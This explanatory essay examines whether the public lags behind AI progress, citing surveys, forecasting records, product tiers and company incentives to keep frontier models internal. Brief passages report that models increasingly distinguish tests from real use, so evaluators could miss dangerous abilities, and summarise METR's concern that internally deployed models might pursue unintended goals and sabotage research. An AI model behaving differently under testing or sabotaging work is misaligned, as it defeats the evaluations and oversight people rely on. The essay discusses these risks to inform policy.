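# Public awareness of AI progress and why AI companies may disclose little about their models' capabilities

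## The claim that the public is behind, and the terms needed to test it

Public awareness of AI progress is what people outside the AI industry know or believe about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies decide when to sell a model, which tests to run on it and which results to publish. Everyone else learns about the technology from the products, what the companies write about them, and a small number of independent testers, journalists and leakers.

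Many people who work on AI think the public has fallen behind. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, and calls the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense". Two months later, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) used the term "capability overhang" for a related gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Both statements are mostly about how people use AI, which is slightly different from what they believe about it, since someone may know that a model can write software but have no software to write.

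A more pointed version of the complaint adds that the companies have reasons to leave the public's picture uncorrected.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. What the public believes about AI lags behind what the technology can do.
2. Part of the frontier is out of public sight, because companies use their best models before anyone else can.
3. The companies have reasons to keep it out of sight.
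4. Therefore the public will not correct its beliefs in time to influence the decisions that matter.

One of these premises can be true when another is false. The public could be badly out of date even if every model were on sale and every test result were published online. A company could keep a model to itself for months only because safety testing takes that long. And companies with a motive to stay quiet sometimes disclose information anyway, because they have other motives too.

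The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that aren't among the three premises. The first is that nobody else, such as a regulator, an outside tester or an employee who talks to a journalist, provides the missing information. The second is that people make the important decisions before the information becomes public.

"Behind" is a loose word as well, since there are at least four things a person can be unaware of:

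- What released models can do. Anyone with a subscription and some patience can check this.
- What unreleased models can do. Outsiders depend here on the company, on testers to whom the company gives access, or on leaks.
- How fast both are improving. An afternoon with a chatbot gives one point on a curve and no information about the slope.
- How companies use AI to build AI. The evidence sits in their internal records, and the quantity of interest is AI R&D acceleration, the degree to which AI speeds up the research and development of further AI.

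A programmer who uses a coding agent every day may know released models better than most journalists do but have no idea what models theagent's developer uses internally. Someone who has never used a chatbot may overestimate the pace of progress, expecting machines to take every job within two years, while underestimating what current products can do. Evidence that people are unaware in one of these ways doesn't necessarily show that they are unaware in the others.

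### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of data. They then pre-train the model by running billions or trillions of examples through it on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. They alternate between refining and testing until the results satisfy them, then combine the model with other software to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and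 other tools. Extra software around a model, known as scaffolding, can let it plan and carry out long tasks, so the same model may achieve much more in one setting than in another.

The next stage is deployment, which can be internal or external (to customers or the public). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests how the model behaves and monitors it closely. During external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale.

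Writers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, limit the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Meta uses a similar definition, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this definition excludes models that do sensitive work inside a company while customers also use them. Under the narrow definition, a model no longer counts once it goes on sale, even if the company is still using it to write the code for its successor. A broader definition, which covers a company's use of a model for its own work whether or not the public can use it, is better suited to the question of public awareness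 because that work can stay hidden after the model is released.

Two measurements describe how far the public trails the company. Release lag is the time between most employees getting a model and the public getting it or one equally capable. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability, on a given date, between the company's best internal model and its best released one. People often confuse the two, but one can change without the other. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that when progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger capability gap. Suppose a company's models steadily gain 12 points a year on some index, and the public waits three months for each one. The capability gap is then about 3 points. If the pace doubles and the wait stays the same, the gap grows to about 6 points.

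Measured ability comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a score, which lets people compare models. SWE-Bench, for example, measures how many real problems in open-source software an AI agent can fix. Companies report these results in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, tests and risks. They usually publish it at release, so readers tend to learn about a model after the company's staff have started working with it.

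Published test scores can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better on pre-release tests than in practical work, because the tests leave out many of the complications of real tasks. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which means testers could miss dangerous abilities.

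### Where the argument came from

The best-known statement of the first premise is *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely, published in Time on 8 January 2025. Late in 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and a series of articles declared that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model with record scores on several very hard benchmarks, but many mainstream news sites did not mention it.

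Lovely's explanation was that AI had improved in areas most people never look at. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions; by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had passed human experts. The top score on the verified version of SWE-Bench rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Meanwhile, ordinary users kept encountering chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry". In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely recalled predicting in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, and said he now thought he had been wrong. His Time article had also cited a paper on the productivity of scientists using AI, but Time removed the reference after MIT disowned the paper.

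The o3 story is good evidence that people can miss progress but poor evidence of concealment, since OpenAI had publicly announced the model and its scores. The main change since then has been in the tests. Lovely described a contest set by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, in which the median engineer still beat AI agents on research tasks longer than two hours. By April 2026, Charnock and colleagues were warning that this benchmark, RE-Bench, might be close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high to be distinguished.

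Nine days after Lovely's essay, METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Most safety policies at the time centred on testing a model before its public release. METR argued that this makes sense when the main danger comes from customers, but that a powerful AI can do harm while only its owner has it. Thieves might steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it. Employees might misuse the model, or it might pursue goals its makers never intended and sabotage research along the way. A company that develops a model in secret and announces it only at release would impose those risks "without the public's knowledge or consent".

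METR also argued that knowledge of a capability is a defence. For example, people who know that a model can generate photorealistic pictures of any scene can distrust pictures that might otherwise fool them. METR conceded that secrecy provides some security and did not ask companies to announce everything. It asked for tests before widespread internal use, published policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Since then, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice have extended some duties to internal use, and OpenAI has reported a case much like the one METR had in mind. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company said that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that its earlier tests missed, and that it paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring.

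Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya gave the second and third premises their fullest statement in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025). They wrote that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. Their leading example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. They thought some of this delay was good because it leaves time for safety testing, but they worried that companies would also hold models back for competitive reasons. Once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling it gives rivals the same tool the company uses to speed up its own research, so the gap between internal and public models could widen and some systems might never be released. They make the case at greater length in *Managing Risks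 from Internal AI Systems*, which is mainly about theft and sabotage and treats public ignorance as a side effect.

In 2025, much of this was still a forecast. Stix and colleagues predicted in April of that year that companies might cut back external release for competitive gain, and they acknowledged a significant information gap about how companies used AI internally. Mills (2026) has since reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios story from 24 November, that staff at both companies worry about models they think may be too dangerous to release. Patel, writing a week later and explicitly reasoning from incentives, expects the lag and the gap both to grow by default, because preparing a public release slows down a company that is racing to automate its own research.

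### What would count against each step

The first premise would fail if surveys showed that the public's expectations match or exceed what the technology can do. It would also weaken if the technology turned out to be less capable than insiders suppose. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) offers evidence of this second kind. It compares estimates of task horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious problem for the steeper forecasts, but someone who thinks AI is just a better search engine could still be underestimating it even if the lower figures are right.

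The second premise can be tested partly by measuring the release lag and the capability gap. If both are small, little is hidden from the public. Disclosure could also defeat the premise, which requires the public to lack information about unreleased models as well as access to them. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a leap in cyber abilities, before releasing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. These answers help only a little in testing the premise, because the sample is small and they are expectations.

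Evidence that companies gain by disclosing their models' capabilities would count against the third premise. The same interviewees named several forces that bring capabilities into the open, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. OpenAI's remark about the "immense" gap is also evidence against the premise, since a firm that wanted the public to stay ignorant would be unlikely to mention the gap. But the remark concerned what people could already do with AI, and telling customers that they underuse a product is ordinary marketing. Candour about unreleased models would be stronger evidence. Even if the premise is true, a company may be staying quiet because details would help thieves, in which case most of the argument's accusation would not apply.

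The conclusion depends on timing. If the public gets each model within a few months and a legislature takes two years to pass a law, voters will have seen several generations of models before the vote, and the argument fails for that decision. The argument is stronger for decisions that companies make during the lag, such as whether to let a new model help build the next one. Delaney and Acharya suggest that the lag could serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get it. This only works if somebody tells the security firms about the model. The clearest evidence against the conclusion would be cases in which outsiders learned about an unreleased model early enough to change what its developer, or a government, did with it. Mills had more than two dozen sources, so some of the information gets out.

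## What surveys and past forecasts show about public expectations

Asking ordinary people and people who build AI the same questions is one way to test whether the public is behind. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees, conducted for Anthropic in August 2026. In the survey, 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among US workers, 5% thought AI could handle 80% or more of their current work by then, compared with over half of the Anthropic employees.

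*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the survey, describes the questions. Respondents saw eight tasks, ranging from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI could do each one as well as a skilled professional. They were to consider only technical ability, not whether any employer would use it. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the employees answered questions about 2030.

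Adults and staff largely agreed about what AI can do today, and IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports the same. This counts against the simplest form of the complaint, that people are behind because they don't know what current AI can do. If most adults still pictured the chatbots of 2023, their estimates of current AI should have been well below those of people who work with AI every day.

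Employees and the public could agree and still both be wrong, and eight tasks are a coarse measure. Someone can correctly say that AI writes good emails without knowing that it can also work on a piece of software for hours. IT之家 notes that Anthropic's employees often try models that the company hasn't released. If those models were far ahead of the public ones, employees should have rated present-day AI more highly than everyone else did. They didn't, though perhaps they had only released products in mind, or the tasks were too broad to show the difference. Either way, the survey doesn't support the idea that insiders are seeing a completely different technology.

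The large differences are about the future and how useful AI is at work. The table adds figures from Park and IT之家 to those in the report's summary.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
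| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Unemployment rate that most expect in 2030 | about 8% or lower (workers) | above 12% |
| Median GDP growth in 2030, from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The figures on time savings are about the present. Adults and employees agree about what AI can do but not about how much time it saves them, partly because they use different products for different work. According to Park, answers about time savings contribute more than any others to the gap in implied growth.

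Those growth rates come from a model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), not from forecasts by survey respondents. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and pushes workers to look for jobs in other occupations. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth is 15% a year. The median Anthropic employee's answers imply even faster growth, while the median adult's answers fit the middle scenario, "substantial change".

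The typical American expects growth of 5.4%, more than double last year's 2.2% and slightly above what some economists who are very optimistic about AI consider reasonable. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they expect it to reach the economy with long lags. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5% growth for the next 10 to 15 years and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely. If they're right, the public's growth forecast is roughly accurate and that of Anthropic's employees is far too high, even if the employees are correct about the technology.

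### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and its employees are an unusual benchmark. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job there, and once hired they have a stake in the company's success. Some of their confidence surely comes from knowledge, but the survey can't separate that from the effects of self-selection and self-interest. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist and a co-author of the survey, defended it by saying that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家. That is a reason to study Anthropic's employees, but using AI early doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting its progress.

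The sample of adults has weaknesses too. Park explains that the polling firm Morning Consult drew it from an opt-in online panel, so it leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Morning Consult weighted the answers to match the population on age, sex, education, income and other traits, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences.

The treatment of "don't know" matters more. Adults could choose that answer, while employees could only skip the question. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose it, depending on the question, and the reported percentages exclude them. Including them lowers the share of adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Even if all of them leaned towards yes, the share would be at most 52%, still far below the employees' 91%. The gap on this question is therefore real, but the reported agreement about the present is weaker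 than it looks because it leaves out the adults who said they didn't know.

Public opinion may also be changing. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery, up from 39% a month earlier. Sampling error would not normally produce a five-point rise in samples this large. Implied growth barely changed (5.6% against 5.4%).

Respondents may have understood "Nobel-level discovery" in different ways. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Respondents who count that as a discovery by AI set a much lower bar for 2030 than those who imagine a machine choosing the problem, running the experiments and writing the paper. AI company employees and the general public may well differ as much in how they interpret the phrase as in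 how fast they expect AI to progress.

The question about people's own jobs is even harder to interpret, because the jobs are so different. IT之家 notes that a larger share of ordinary workers do manual or service work, and that people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the least. A roofer who says that AI won't do 80% of roofing by 2030 isn't necessarily unaware of AI progress. Anthropic's workplace is also very unusual. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents there were working six times as many hours as employees.

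People also tend to exempt themselves from their predictions about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a national poll from April 2025, found that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. The Nobel question is therefore better evidence of what the public thinks about AI than the question about jobs.

Anthropic's customers may fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About 33% said Claude could already handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said it could do their whole job. The headline slightly overstates this result, since about half of users put the share above 30% and fewer put it above 50%.

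### Experts outside the companies

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

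In that wave, the public expected slower progress than the experts did on a narrow technical question. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

The public had also changed its mind less. The institute asks panellists to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rose by 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times and by 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public, who had started lowest. A lot happened in AI during those months, so the public's small change is some evidence that the news reached ordinary people slowly or didn't impress them.

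But the experts' forecasts also differ greatly from those of Anthropic's employees. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050, which together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The median Anthropic employee, according to IT之家, expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. These are different questions, since a system could be very good at AI research but bad at running a law firm, but it seems unlikely that the same person would typically give both answers.

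For the AGI question, panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This framing probably pushes the dates later, because experts can take years to agree on something that has already happened. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after an error over a similarly framed question, which a blogger called titotal has analysed in detail.

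The public and experts largely agree about how much the world will change by late 2030. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) cites a survey last spring of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public, in which about 80% of each group expected the world in late 2030 to differ little from today's.

### What independent polls measure

Polls by organisations with no commercial interest in AI agree on how people feel about it, but they give less information about what people know. In an AP-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 64% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it's too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise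 protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

Most people have clearly noticed something about AI progress, but the 64% is not proof that they have noticed its pace. The answer "too fast" combines a belief about speed with a judgment about what speed is acceptable. Someone who thinks AI improves slowly but dislikes any improvement would give the same answer as someone who reads each new system card.

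A better measure is how soon people expect AI to affect them. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national survey that Elon University ran in May, in which 18% of adults said AI already heavily influences their daily routine, 45% expected it to within five years and only 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. The share of adults using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, every week had risen from 52% in early 2025 to 65%. These results suggest that the public neither ignores AI nor regards it as a fad.

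In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, more negative than positive.

Pew's recent work shows people who aren't sure, a group that other polls tend to hide. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June. The public was split on whether AI would improve patients' health, and large shares were unsure about its effects. The Pew Research Center (2025), using surveys from 2024, found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including for jobs. This finding often gets too much weight in arguments about public ignorance, because experts and the public can disagree about whether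 AI is good while agreeing about how capable it is.

None of these polls tests factual knowledge of AI. Nobody asked a random sample of adults whether AI can win a mathematics olympiad, or how long a software task it can finish, and then scored the answers. Anthropic's questions about the present come closest, but the answers were scored against the opinions of Anthropic's staff.

### Forecasts that have come due

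A gap between two groups' forecasts doesn't show which group is wrong. The employees may expect too much by 2030, the adults may expect too little, or both. The employees know more, but that doesn't settle the question, because they also have more reason to believe in rapid progress. The 39% is the share of adults with an opinion who expect a Nobel-level discovery on time, not the probability of one. If the discovery doesn't arrive on time, the other 61% will have been right.

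Settling the matter requires looking at predictions whose outcomes are now known. Forecasters often grade these with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasts have done worst so far on mathematics. In 2022, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and specialists in the field at 8.6%. An AI system reached that level in July 2025. The Brier scores are about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the specialists, so both groups did far worse than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25.

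Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so a single miss proves little. But the next forecast about mathematics also underestimated the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, had been solved when the panel answered. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

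The experts correctly judged it more likely than not, but they expected it much too late. Spreading their 60% evenly over the years to 2040 gives only about a 5% chance of its happening by November 2026. Their actual estimate for that date was probably even lower, since most people expect AI to be better at mathematics in 2039 than in 2026.

The proof is also relevant to Anthropic's survey, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to qualify as a "Nobel-level" discovery. A strict reader could still say that the question remains open, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and Alpöge guided the approach. Four years before the deadline, the 91% who expected such a discovery by then look much closer to the truth than the adults who expected it later or never.

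A third forecast includes the public. In the spring wave of LEAP, panellists predicted the longest task horizon, at 80% success, that any AI model would reach on METR's software benchmark by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

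All three groups expected fast progress at first, with the record doubling in eight months, but the public and the experts then expected a sharp slowdown. The public's median date for going from 3 hours to 8, which takes less than one and a half further doublings, was 2037. The experts thought that slightly more than one doubling would take until 2030. Both groups were forecasting the benchmark itself, whereas a slow forecast for the economy would be sensible if Naam is right that such benchmarks run far ahead of AI's performance in real work.

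According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. A graph in the essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) shows that in May 2026, AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus were approaching the accuracy of the site's crowd but were still well behind its professionals. If the essay's title is correct, Cowen was much closer. Professional forecasters also object to some accounts of their views. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the institute's summary made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating the institute's forecasting benchmark, when the full report was more qualified.

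Insiders have made mistakes in the opposite direction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year after that deadline, *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) put Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges at "over 80%". That share is high, but it seems to be short of 90% even at a company well placed to reach it, and most employers are far below that.

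The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, have also revised their predictions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. The predicted dates haven't arrived yet, so the revisions show only that people who follow the field full-time can be unsure by several years in either direction.

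The public also seems to expect AI layoffs too soon. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If that were accurate, about one worker in five would lose their job to AI. The two years aren't over, but US unemployment was only 4.2% in October 2026, according to IT之家, and losses on that scale would be hard to miss. The 20% average may be inflated, because people who have no idea often say "fifty-fifty". Even so, it doesn't fit well with the idea that the public thinks nothing is happening in AI.

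The errors therefore depend more on the subject than on the group making the forecast. Superforecasters and experts underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, and so did the public on the one question with figures for all three groups. Amodei's predictions of when AI would take over people's work were too early, and American workers' predictions probably are too. Anthropic's rank-and-file staff have no comparable record because they made their predictions only in August.

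The experts' forecasting errors are evidence against blaming public ignorance on secrecy. Superforecasters and specialists could read every published benchmark result, and they still gave the olympiad gold less than a 10% chance. No company was hiding a model of that quality in 2022. More disclosure might have improved their forecasts a little, but they mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, which nobody could have looked up.

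## Why people who use AI can still misjudge it

Most American adults use a large language model every week, according to the Elon University poll, so their impression of AI comes at least partly from first-hand experience. That experience is better evidence than hearsay, but it is limited to how one product handled their own tasks at the time.

### The model behind the chat window

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises an April 2026 post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. Karpathy argued that two groups of people were talking past each other. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and remembered the silly mistakes. The other paid for the newest models and used them for professional programming, mathematics and research, through coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's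 Claude Code. Karpathy thought both experiences were real, since the voice mode could fumble an easy question while the best model for paying users spent an hour restructuring an entire code base.

Karpathy was generalising from a social media feed, but the difference between the products is easy to confirm. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model and gave April 2024, two years earlier, as its knowledge cutoff. Yet people tend to assume that the AI they can speak to is the smartest one.

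OpenAI has since fixed this. In July 2026 it released new voice models that pass harder questions to a stronger model in the background, at first GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT by then, though that figure includes people who only dictated their messages. Willison (2026), who had mostly stopped using the old model because it was so weak, called the new one very impressive. Since September, OpenAI (2026) has let voice mode use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who formed an opinion of voice mode in the spring and hasn't tried it since is still judging the old model.

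The best figures on how many people reached the stronger models come from August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a "router". This software read each query and chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the effect. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and among subscribers to the Plus plan it rose from 7% to 24%. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for almost a year by then, and on a typical day 93% of its Plus subscribers hadn't touched one. (Some of them may have used one on other days, so the share who had never tried one was smaller.)

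The model a person gets in ChatGPT today depends on their plan and which part of ChatGPT they open. The table uses the plans in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. From weakest to strongest, the models are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra.

| Plan | Best model in ordinary chat | Best model in the tools for coding and longer work |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go (the cheapest paid plan) | Luna | Terra, for coding only |
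| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| Pro | GPT-6 Astra, up to a limit | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI offers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in its work and coding tools but not in ordinary chat, so a Plus subscriber who only chats will never use it, despite paying for it.

Most users are on the top row. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports just over 100 million paying subscribers, or about one user in twelve. That count includes business seats, and if it also includes Go subscribers, fewer than one in twelve can chat with anything better than Luna. The vendor Airefs, citing OpenAI's figures, reports 35 million weekly users of the work and coding tools, about 3% of the total. Some people who use free ChatGPT at home have a better model at work, so these figures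 understate how many people have seen one.

How much worse the free product is depends on the task. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default. On questions like these, the free product is only a little worse.

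The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* is more critical. OpenAI had objected to an earlier version of the article, saying that free users were better off than before. The Decoder accepted this but replied that free users no longer get any access to the company's frontier reasoning models. It said the difference in quality was hard to miss in its own tests, and that many people don't know about it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". Both positions can be true, because a free product can improve every few months while the best product moves further ahead of it. Someone who uses only the free product will notice the improvement but not the growing gap.

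### Gains where answers can be checked

Even if everyone used the best model, not everyone would have Karpathy's experience, because recent models have improved far more at some things than at others. Much of the difference comes from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The program can check software by running tests and mathematics by comparing the result with a known answer. These checks are cheap and need no human judge, so a company can run them in enormous numbers.

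Nobody has an equally good check for whether a condolence letter has the right tone. People can rate the letters, but they are slow and disagree with each other. Karpathy also gave a commercial reason, that business customers pay more for technical work and companies therefore put most of their effort there.

Few ChatGPT requests are about coding. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice now makes up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and help with coding 4.6%. The coding share has fallen, which may be partly because programmers are moving to specialised tools such as Codex. Even so, the typical ChatGPT request is in an area where progress has been slower or harder to see.

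"Harder to see" may be the more important half of that. If a model's recipe was already fine in 2024, a newer model has little room to improve on it. A drop in mistakes is also hard to notice. Suppose 10% of an old model's answers about money and health contained a factual error. A 62% reduction would bring that to just under 4%, so a person who asked 20 such questions would get about one faulty answer instead of two. They would have to recognise the errors to know that anything had changed. A programmer can more easily notice that an agent now finishes a job it used to abandon halfway.

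Karpathy's argument is about where the gains are largest, so it doesn't imply that models' writing and advice haven't improved. It also predicts that programmers should be the best judges of AI progress, which is only partly true.

### How much computing power a task gets

Two people can use the same model and see very different results, because results also depend on how much computing power goes into each task. A model can use more computing power by reasoning for longer. Several copies can also work on different parts of a job at once, as the Pro version of GPT-6 has done since October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Where a program can check the answer, a company can try many times and keep the attempt that works.

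Two people can honestly reach different conclusions about the same model because one tries a problem more times than the other. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. A subscriber who tries it once will probably conclude that AI can't do it. Someone who runs 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success, since the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gain is smaller.

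Subscriptions limit how much computing power users can apply to a task. OpenAI's top individual plan costs $500 a month, and even Pro subscribers have an allowance for the strongest model in chat. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches to a weaker model once a subscriber uses up the week's allowance. AI companies use their models on a larger scale internally. Anthropic's agents, for example, work far more hours than its employees do, but this is a poor measure of how large the difference is, since hours of work don't translate directly into computing power per task.

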